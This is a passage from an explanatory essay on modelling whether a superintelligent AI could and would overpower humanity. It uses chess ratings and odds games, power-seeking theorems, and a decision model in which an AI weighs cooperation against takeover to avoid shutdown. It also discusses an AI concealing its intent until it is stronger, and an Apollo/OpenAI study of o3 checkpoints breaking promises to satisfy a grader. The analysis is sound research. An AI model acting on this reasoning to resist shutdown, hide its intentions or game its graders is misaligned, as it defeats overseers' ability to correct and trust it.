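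This would rule out a model only if taken at face value. Vinge made predictions in the same essay that didn't depend on knowing what a superhuman mind would think of. He expected progress to speed up once such minds were driving it, expected attempts to confine one to fail, and listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the intuition into a short proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

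The proof only rules out predicting every decision precisely and consistently, and Yampolskiy himself says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. For example, a chess beginner can often guess a grandmaster's next move when the grandmaster has just lost a queen and can take the opponent's queen in return. The proof also counts anyone who reaches the same decisions as the AI as equally intelligent, however long they take, but a prediction that takes a year is useless if the AI acts within a second. Finally, the proof has to assume that the person works unaided. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, includes the qualification "without machine aid" because anyone can find out a chess program's next move by running the program. To predict a superintelligence this way, people would have to build it first.

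Yampolskiy's proof alone doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, because how dangerous an unpredictable system is depends on what it is able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that a novice can't foresee a strong chess program's moves but knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

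### Replacing moves with outcomes

In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished the unpredictability of an intelligent agent from that of a random number generator. As an agent gets better at planning, an observer becomes less sure of its next action but more sure of the final result. This is called Vingean uncertainty, and Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's description of it as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

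*Vingean uncertainty* explains how both can be true with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you, knowing little about chess, give each a 5% chance. Over many such turns, the moves you rated at 5% will come up 5% of the time, so your probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a second program, RandomBlue, picks each move by drawing at random from your probabilities. On any single turn, your predictions for the two programs are the same. But over a whole game you expect to lose to Deep Blue, while RandomBlue moves its pieces without a plan. A strange move is therefore probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue does, it has probably found something you missed.

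Anyone who builds a simulation or a probability tree can make the mistake of modelling RandomBlue, a planner that chooses at random, in place of a skilled one. Suppose a plan has three stages with ten options each, and only one option works at each stage. A modeller who can't tell which option works might give each a 10% chance of being chosen and conclude that the plan succeeds one time in a thousand. That is right for a random planner, but one that can recognise the options that work succeeds nearly every time, and the modeller can know this without knowing which options those are. The number to estimate is therefore the chance that the AI can find the options that work.

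Chess players have a standard way of estimating such a number. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a gap of 400 points, the power is 10^(−1), or 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

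| Rating gap | Calculation | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1/1.1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 800 | 1/1.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 1/1.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The formula gives the result of a contest from one number and contains no moves, so someone who has never played chess can use it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this idea to AI on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess engine, but could easily predict the winner. They say smarter AI systems will likewise be harder to predict step by step and more certain to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

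### What a rating takes for granted

A modeller could use this method by rating humanity and the AI and calculating who prevails, but the model would need a substitute for each of the conditions that make ratings work in chess. Chess has fixed rules and a long record of results, one scale of skill fits most players reasonably well, and there is room to play far better than people do.

Room for improvement is the easiest to check. *What is Vinge's principle?* restricts the principle to "rich" domains, where perfect play is out of reach for the weaker side. Noughts and crosses doesn't qualify, because a careful adult who knows the game draws every time, even against a superintelligence. Ratings calculated from those games would show no gap, however far apart the two players were at everything else. Some parts of a conflict may resemble noughts and crosses. For example, skill with networks doesn't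 help a machine that has no connection to the outside world and nobody willing to carry a message for it, though persuading somebody to carry the message is a much richer task.

A bigger problem is the lack of results between very unequal players. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their own rating at about 1,100 and gives Stockfish 14 a rating of 3,549. The gap of 2,449 points implies that titotal would win one game in 1.3 million. Nobody has played enough games to check this, and the estimate relies on ratings that connect the two through players in between. titotal warns that such estimates are crude for very large differences and that a real win would probably come from stumbling on a bug. When the gap is this large, the weaker side's chances therefore depend mostly on accidents that the formula leaves out.

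No such chain of results connects people to a superintelligence, so a modeller has to guess *d* rather than measure it. The model only converts that guess into a probability. A guess of 400 gives people a 9% chance, and a guess of 1,200 gives them 0.1%.

A chess player knows every legal move, even without knowing which one the opponent will choose, but nobody has a full list of what an AI could do in the world. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument that people of the tenth century could not have anticipated what people of the twentieth could do to them, although both were the same species. This suggests that a model with a fixed list of options will underestimate the AI. However, people are not limited to a fixed set of moves either, and could, for example, cut the power to a data centre.

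### How far skill makes up for missing pieces

Chess odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, can test the remaining assumption, that one number can sum up a player's strength. They are also the closest thing to a controlled experiment on whether a better planner can overcome a disadvantage in resources.

In the first results, the side with more resources usually beat the better planner. titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish playing without its queen, by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. By the usual values (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), titotal started with 39 points against 30. Trading off all the bishops and knights left 27 points against 18, which raised the lead from 30% to 50% and gave the engine fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish was missing two bishops instead, titotal won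 about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

Stockfish has no special training for such positions, but some versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, do. Several people working independently of the main Leela project took its standard engine and trained it to play humans while starting without certain pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) covers two 2024 matches against grandmasters of almost identical strength, one played before the specialised training and one after it. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, covers three later matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games with long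 thinking times and prize money, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open challenge on a chess website.

The last column below shows the rating gap that each score implies under the Elo formula. A plus sign means the human did better.

| Date | Human side | Leela's handicap | Speed | Human–Leela score | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly blitz | 7–3 | +147 |
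| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly blitz | 4.5–9.5 | −130 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 2–14 | −338 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 4.5–9.5 | −130 |
| November 2025 | 17 players, mostly aged 12 to 23 | Rook | 90 minutes each | 9–22 | −155 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for a human knight | Blitz | 20–14 | +62 |

Nakamura also drew a match of bullet chess, which is faster still, against Leela without its queen. Xiong was the only one of more than a dozen strong players to win the queen-for-knight challenge at that speed. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and nobody else came close to winning.

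The same handicap was enough for one grandmaster in March 2024 but too little for an equally strong one nine months later. The scores imply a swing of about 280 rating points, though from only 24 games. Between the matches, the engine received training in playing from behind. A safety margin measured against one system may therefore not hold for the next, even if the two look equally strong in ordinary play. Estimates for the larger handicap also rose. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave an early estimate of about 2,250 on the site's scale for the queen-for-knight version. In March 2026 Kaufman thought 2,800 was fair, although the first figure is for slower games, which suit humans better.

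Part of the improvement came from avoiding even trades. Kaufman explains that the side with less material should refuse them, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than by 5 to 4. titotal's strategy applies the same principle to the side with more material, which benefits from even trades. Leela also tends to keep positions closed and complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%.

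Thinking time mattered at least as much as training. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,909 in blitz against leading grandmasters, but at 2,321 in the long Jerusalem games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at long time limits an international master, rated around 2,400, would break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster, rated around 2,600, at knight odds. A comparison that ignores the time limit could therefore be wrong by hundreds of rating points, even if it holds resources fixed. A model of conflict has to state how long people have to respond as well as how many resources they have.

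Extra material is also worth less to a player who can't use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, values a knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level, about 600 when that player is rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. By analogy, armies and power stations would be worth much less if the people in charge of them didn't know that a conflict had begun, or couldn't agree on what to do.

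Online results probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while those who keep losing stay, and that many copy the engine's quick pace and play worse as a result. But in Jerusalem, where the games were slow and there was prize money, the players still lost more often than they won.

A modeller could try to put all this into the formula by subtracting a handicap *h*, the rating value of whatever the AI lacks:

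expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*d* − *h*)/400)).

With *d* at 1,200, the AI's expected score is 97% if *h* is 600 and 9% if *h* is 1,600. The chess results show that the model should include *h*, and that *h* changes with training, thinking time and the skill of the side with the extra pieces. They don't indicate what *h* would be for data centres against armies.

### Chance, hidden information and experiments

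Chess has no dice, and the world does. Suppose that luck alone decides a share *c* of contests, with even chances for both sides, and that skill decides the rest. If *E* is the Elo score without luck, then

expected score = (1 − *c*)*E* + *c*/2.

With *c* at 20%, a 1,200-point advantage gives a score of 90% instead of 99.9%, and no further increase in skill can raise it above 90%. A plan that needs ten such successes works only about 35% of the time. But if one success is enough and failure has no consequences, two attempts give a 99% chance of success. Whether the modeller assumes the AI gets a second try matters more here than another thousand points of skill.

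Some systems are too sensitive to small errors for any planner to forecast. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather, for which simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. In another example from AI Impacts, a pinball bounces between round disks, and each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about its position by about five. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

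Such limits apply to forecasting, and a planner can often do without a forecast. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by responding to changes in temperature, although nobody can say when it will next switch on the heating. A pinball player can use the flippers to keep the ball in play for more than 12 bounces. Chaos rules out plans that depend on a precise prediction a month ahead, but it hinders a planner much less if the planner has the sensors and time to watch what happens and correct its course.

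Another difference is that both chess players see the whole board, while an AI and its human opponents could hide information from each other. titotal thinks that secrets, betrayal, new technology and a wider choice of strategies all favour the more intelligent side. The claim about secrets is plausible, because a better planner should be better at working out what others are hiding and at hiding its own intentions. But an AI could also be ignorant of things that no reasoning would reveal, such as which of its messages people are reading. That uncertainty might force a cautious planner to give up an otherwise excellent plan.

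Pinker raised the need for experiments as a limit on any intelligence. A chess engine can practise against itself indefinitely because its copy of the rules is perfect. Vinge emphasised that humans can run "what if's" in their heads instead of waiting for natural selection to try things out, and he expected machines to do this far faster. But a simulation can replace an experiment only if someone already knows the rules well enough to simulate them. If a project needs six months of thinking and six months of waiting for test results, a mind that thinks a million times faster, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity, would cut the total from twelve months to about six. To save more time, it would have to find a way to need fewer tests or run them side by side. Vinge's strong superhumanity, a mind that is better as well as faster, might manage that, but how much time it saved would depend on the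 science.

### Bounding a planner that nobody can predict

Modellers who can't calculate what an AI would achieve may still be able to put a lower or upper bound on it.

Plans that people can already describe give a lower bound on the AI's chance of success. Suppose experts describe a plan that would give a competent human organisation, with the same resources as the AI, a 5% chance of success. An AI that is at least as good at choosing plans and carrying them out has at least a 5% chance, since it could adopt that plan if it found nothing better. If the experts describe three plans, with chances of 2%, 3% and 5%, the bound is still 5% when the AI can try only one. It rises to 9.7% if the AI can try all three, the plans succeed or fail independently, and a failure doesn't hinder the next attempt.

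This avoids the need to guess at superhuman strategy, but the AI must match people at every task in the plan, including any physical work. Being better on average isn't enough. The plan must also work in practice. People who can describe it can also prepare for it, so the 5% has to allow for the defences they would put up. The true figure could be far above the bound, because a better planner may have options nobody has thought of, like the weapons that the imagined observer of apes and ground sloths could not have listed.

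Physical limits put an upper bound on what any planner can do. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Nielsen, who argued against Vinge that people can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. Yampolskiy also quotes Nick Bostrom, who went further and predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Even a very clever planner should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. An AI whose only power supply is 100 megawatts can use at most 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, so any plan that needs more must include a way to get it.

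How secure such a bound is depends on its source. A bound based on conservation of energy is about as secure as anything in science. A bound based on how long a factory needs to build a copy of itself with current engineering is less secure, because a better engineer might shorten that time. Modellers are tempted to mix the two kinds because secure bounds are usually too loose to be of much use and tighter ones are open to challenge.

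The gap between the bounds may be very wide. If the lower bound is 5% and physics rules out nothing relevant, the model's result is a range from 5% to 100%. That can still be enough for a decision if the same precaution makes sense at both ends, as it did with the fatality rates in *Report 9*.

### The objection that the world is not a chessboard

titotal wrote the chess post partly in answer to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles thought the details of the fight weren't worth discussing because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal's reply is that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that if people discovered a rogue AI early, their advantage might be much larger than a queen. The AI could be facing the world's armies while still relying on people for electricity. The argument that a sufficiently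 intelligent opponent always finds a way would also have "proved" that Stockfish beats titotal without its queen, and it didn't.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that superior intelligence alone decides the outcome. The later matches weaken it, since Leela plays far better from behind than Stockfish did against titotal, but they don't refute it. There is always some imbalance too large for any skill to overcome, and Leela would still lose to a competent player if it started with only a king.

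A reader commenting on titotal's post raises a stronger objection. An AI that wanted to win would not reveal itself when it was weakest, so people would have to notice the threat before they could use their advantage, and detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. In odds chess, the game starts with the stronger player already missing pieces, but a patient AI could delay a conflict until it had overcome its disadvantage. Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because people might discover it or replace it with a newer system. Estimating how quickly the balance could shift would require a model of growth.

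The chess example does show that someone can be confident of an outcome without being able to predict the steps, and its defenders can reply that it was never meant to represent the world. But an observer can be confident about Stockfish because they already know its goal and how it has done against players like us. With a future AI, people would know neither for certain. Deep Blue's programmers were in between, since they knew its goal was to win but had to play the match to find out whether it could.

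### What "superintelligent" has to mean in a model

If a modeller defines a superintelligence as a system that achieves whatever it aims at, the model will show that it can take over the world, because the definition already includes this. If the modeller defines it only as a system that scores higher than people on tests of reasoning, they can't draw conclusions about a conflict without also specifying how those scores affect its outcome.

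A usable definition has to compare the AI's probability of success at a named task, given stated resources, time and opposition, with that of the best human organisation in the same position. The AI's advantage can then differ from task to task. It might be large for finding flaws in software, moderate for a project that has to wait for laboratory results, and zero for forecasting a pinball's thirteenth bounce or winning at noughts and crosses. The modeller can use measurements of performance where they exist and the bounds where they don't.

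Such a definition is much less dramatic than the usual one and takes more work, since the modeller has to defend a separate number for each task. A critic can also accept that an AI would be superhuman at writing software and still dispute that it could run a power grid without people. The definition covers only what the AI could do if it tried and leaves open what it would want to do.

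## What the AI would have to want: models of power-seeking and conflict

An AI that could defeat humanity would still need a reason to try. People who expect extinction usually say the reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in prose. Others have since tried to prove it, and one recent model is used with the thesis to derive when an AI would choose to take over.

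### Goals as rewards

Much of this work uses the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that makes one choice after another. At each step, the world is in one of a set of states and the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, a number for how much the agent values being there, and the rewards together represent its goal. The discount factor *γ* is how much the agent values the next step relative to this one. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value if *γ* is 0.99, and less than 0.003% if *γ* is 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 100 if *γ* is 0.99 and 10 if *γ* is 0.9. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

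### Why most reward functions favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies have in common when the rewards are unknown. Suppose a robot must end up in one of four states and stay there: switched off, or in room A, B or C. The states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so it will choose the state with the highest reward. In 18 of the 24 possible orders, that state is a room, because three of the four states are rooms.

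The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that going right offers a copy of everything that going left offers, with different states in the same pattern, and perhaps some extra options. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right. The theorem requires this symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller. "Most reward functions" means that, of all the ways to distribute the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

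This is much weaker than "almost all". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the fraction of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown from at least half to at least three-quarters in a toy environment. It also suggests that in a richer environment, such as Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

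Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets for being in that state, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If each reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the only reward available is that state's own. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

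The theorem applies to optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also note that designers don't pick rewards at random. The theorem doesn't cover killing. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

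### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorem provides, namely that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money is useful for most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why an AI that was already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would start trying.

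He then argues that the number of states is a poor guide, because it depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. Suppose engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. The AI can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms, the highest reward lies in Dreamland for 97% of the possible arrangements. One could conclude that telling an AI about Dreamland makes it safe. More plausibly, a sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them accordingly. Alexander found the same fault in Cowen's way of counting possible futures.

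A defender could answer that most realistic goals are about things found outside Dreamland, such as factories, money and people, while Dreamland contains only sheep. That seems right, but it depends on an assumption about which goals an AI is likely to have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to need one.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. An AI's goals likewise come from its training. He accepts that training can go wrong, as when an agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He thinks such errors become less likely in systems that have learned from most of human knowledge. When he asked GPT-4o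 whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad's objection applies to reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones. If an AI's goals depend on its training, people can't determine them by counting possible goals and have to examine what training produces.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has randomly chosen desires. He asks which choices this makes more likely than chance. In a single choice between two acts, neither act is more likely than the other, because random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. But in more complicated decisions, he finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

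Simple cases show where the last two biases come from. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and can take only one. She takes the first only if it is her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits. Now suppose she can choose prize *a* or prize *b*, but would always choose *a* if she changed her desires. Changing them makes sense only if she prefers getting *a* with altered desires to getting either prize with her present ones. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a two-thirds chance that she keeps her desires.

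Gallow finds no comparable bias towards acquiring resources, technology or greater intelligence. If an agent only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire them would waste time. The three biases don't clearly favour killing people either. A plan to exterminate humanity leaves a great deal to chance, because its outcome depends on how people respond, and a world without other agents might offer fewer choices. A bias towards later choices can even favour risking death. If the safe option ends a game while each survived round of Russian roulette offers another choice, Sia is biased towards roulette.

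### When power is useful for almost any goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He describes an agent's position by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it could bring about. An agent has more power if its range is wider, and Tarsney tries four definitions of "wider".

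On the simplest definition, one range of outcomes is larger than another if it contains all of the other's outcomes. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the larger range, because it gives up nothing by doing so. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. The other two definitions let the modeller relabel outcomes before comparing ranges, and they support weaker predictions. Survival usually counts as power even on the strict definitions, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had died.

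Real options are rarely nested so neatly, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster values the options at 1 and 11/12, so it prefers the first. An agent that cares about only one outcome values them at 1/9 and 1/4 and prefers the second, so which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants.

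The problem largely disappears when one option is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would choose that option, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require large sacrifices. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that has a good chance of winning outright, and much less useful for one with powerful rivals. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another chose, each has absolute power over the pizza. He leaves open what an agent would do if its bid for power might fail and failure would leave it much worse off.

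### Saklakov's model of a takeover decision

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that can cooperate or take over at each step. If it cooperates, it earns a reward *r*, and people then shut it down permanently with probability *p*. This hazard rate, the chance of shutdown in each step given that it hasn't happened yet, is constant. If the AI takes over, which always succeeds in this model, it loses a one-off amount *C* and earns nothing during that step, then earns *r* at every later step without any risk of shutdown.

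The chance of still running after *t* steps of cooperation is (1 − *p*)^*t*, so the expected reward is *r* + *γ*(1 − *p*)*r* + *γ*²(1 − *p*)²*r* and so on. Summing the series gives

value of cooperation = *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

value of takeover = −*C* + *γr*/(1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 1, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and takeover 99 − *C*. The AI gains by taking over as long as the cost is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. If *γ* is 0.9 instead, cooperation is worth 9.17 and takeover 9 − *C*, so the AI prefers to cooperate even when takeover costs nothing. At zero cost, the AI prefers takeover only if *γ* exceeds

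*γ*\* = (1 − √*p*)/(1 − *p*),

which is about 0.91 for a 1% shutdown risk.

This threshold exists only because a takeover uses up a step. An instantaneous takeover would be worth 10 − *C* at *γ* = 0.9, and if *C* were zero, it would beat cooperation at any discount factor above zero. The length of a step therefore matters a good deal, but the model doesn't define it, so a step could be an hour or a year.

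Avoiding shutdown is also the AI's only motive for takeover. If *p* is zero, cooperation is worth 100 to the patient AI and takeover at most 99. The model leaves out any extra resources the AI could gain by taking over, which would give it a second motive. "Takeover" covers anything from disabling an off switch to using force, and the model doesn't include killing or address what the AI would do with people after it won.

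Saklakov concludes that a misaligned AI would remove the threat of shutdown for "almost all reward functions", citing Turner and colleagues. But their theorem supports this only for "at least half" of reward functions, and only under a particular way of counting them. Saklakov's formula also contradicts the claim, because an AI with a *γ* of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 1% has no reason to take over, whatever its task.

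Saklakov represents an aligned AI by making *C* so large that takeover is never worthwhile, which guarantees the result by assumption. A smaller *C* can also keep the AI cooperative, but the more patient the AI is, the larger *C* has to be. With *p* = 0.01, the AI's dislike of seizing power must be worth 49 steps of reward at *γ* = 0.99, 908 steps at 0.999, and about 9,900 at 0.9999. Patience alone can therefore make a given dislike of seizing power too weak to prevent takeover. Thorstad calls something similar "rapid swamping", in which an AI values some other goal so highly that its aversion to disempowering people no longer matters.

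### When a takeover can fail

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The following calculations drop that assumption and are not in his paper. Let *q* be the chance of success, and suppose that an AI that fails gets nothing from then on. If *C* is zero, takeover is better only when

*q* × *γr*/(1 − *γ*) > *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

| Discount factor *γ* | Shutdown risk per step *p* | Value of cooperation | Value of a successful takeover | Success chance needed |
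|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17 | 9 | Not worth it even at 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 90.99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 500.25 | 999 | 50% |

For patient agents, the success chance needed to take the gamble is roughly (1 − *γ*)/((1 − *γ*) + *p*), where *p* is the risk of shutdown per step. This threshold falls as the shutdown risk grows relative to the AI's impatience, 1 − *γ*. At *γ* = 0.99, an AI facing a 1% shutdown risk needs a 50% chance of success, and cutting the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 91%. An AI with a *γ* of 0.999 and a 1% shutdown risk would accept a chance of about 9%.

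In this table, the AI's chance of beating humanity affects whether it tries. A modeller who puts that chance at 30% therefore can't simply multiply it by a separate probability that the AI tries. An AI with a 30% chance would try in the fourth row but not in the second.

The decision also depends on whether the AI gains strength by waiting, and Saklakov notes that he assumes it does not. Suppose it does, and that *γ* is 0.99, *p* is 1%, and the AI's chance of success is now 60%. Trying immediately is worth 59.4. Cooperating for one more step before trying is worth more if the chance rises by just 0.2 percentage points by then. An AI whose chances were improving faster than that would keep cooperating for now, and its behaviour would look the same as that of an AI with no intention of taking over.

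### Pre-emption and promises

Saklakov then lets people respond. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. If a trusted AI would gain by fighting, people who know this will shut it down, and an AI that expects to be shut down has nothing to gain by cooperating. Trust and cooperation are then not an equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. They can be an equilibrium if the AI would lose by fighting. Saklakov also rules out this equilibrium when the AI would do equally well either way, which goes too far, because such an AI has no reason to stop cooperating.

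A more serious problem is that he keeps the same shutdown risk, *p*, when people choose to trust the AI. If trusting an AI means leaving it switched on, *p* should be zero in that case. Cooperation is then worth 100 to the AI and takeover at most 99, so peace is an equilibrium even if the AI is entirely selfish. His result therefore depends partly on people being unable to commit to leaving the AI on, not only on the AI being misaligned.

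A credible promise wouldn't have to remove all risk of shutdown. At *γ* = 0.99, if takeover is certain to succeed and loses the AI no reward, the AI prefers peace when the shutdown risk is below about 1 in 10,000 per step. If takeover loses it ten steps of reward, a risk of 1 in 800 per step is low enough.

Making such a promise credible is harder, because people who keep an off switch will sometimes have good reasons to use it, such as finding a dangerous flaw or building a better system. A promise they couldn't break would require giving up the switch, which would give the AI much of what it could have gained by taking over. The AI would also have to believe the promise.

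People could instead promise to compensate an AI that they shut down, perhaps by completing its task for it. If takeover has a 60% chance of success and *p* is 1%, compensation worth about 18 steps of reward makes cooperation the better choice for the AI. If takeover is certain to succeed, the compensation has to be worth about 98 steps. A deal therefore takes much less compensation while a takeover attempt might well fail, but people still have to be able to bargain with the AI and know its goal well enough to offer something it wants.

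### What studies of trained models say about the premises

Saklakov's model relies mainly on three premises: the AI has a stable goal that reaches far into the future, gives no weight to people, and faces a fixed risk of shutdown whatever it does. The most relevant experiment so far was narrower. It tested whether an AI model does what its developers want or what it believes will earn a high score.

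Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model whose goal is to be helpful and one whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model further on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other's implied that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers finishing the task. If the first copy then favours finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model's beliefs about the grader must be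 influencing its behaviour.

One test used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

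This weakens the reassurance Thorstad took from GPT-4o's answer about tumours. The late o3 version often acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and still chose what it believed the grader rewarded, so a model can understand why an action is wrong and still take it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model gave people no weight. It concerned broken promises in coding tasks, where nobody risked serious harm, and the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training might only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings, without changing what it prefers. They cite preliminary evidence from a 2025 study, in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

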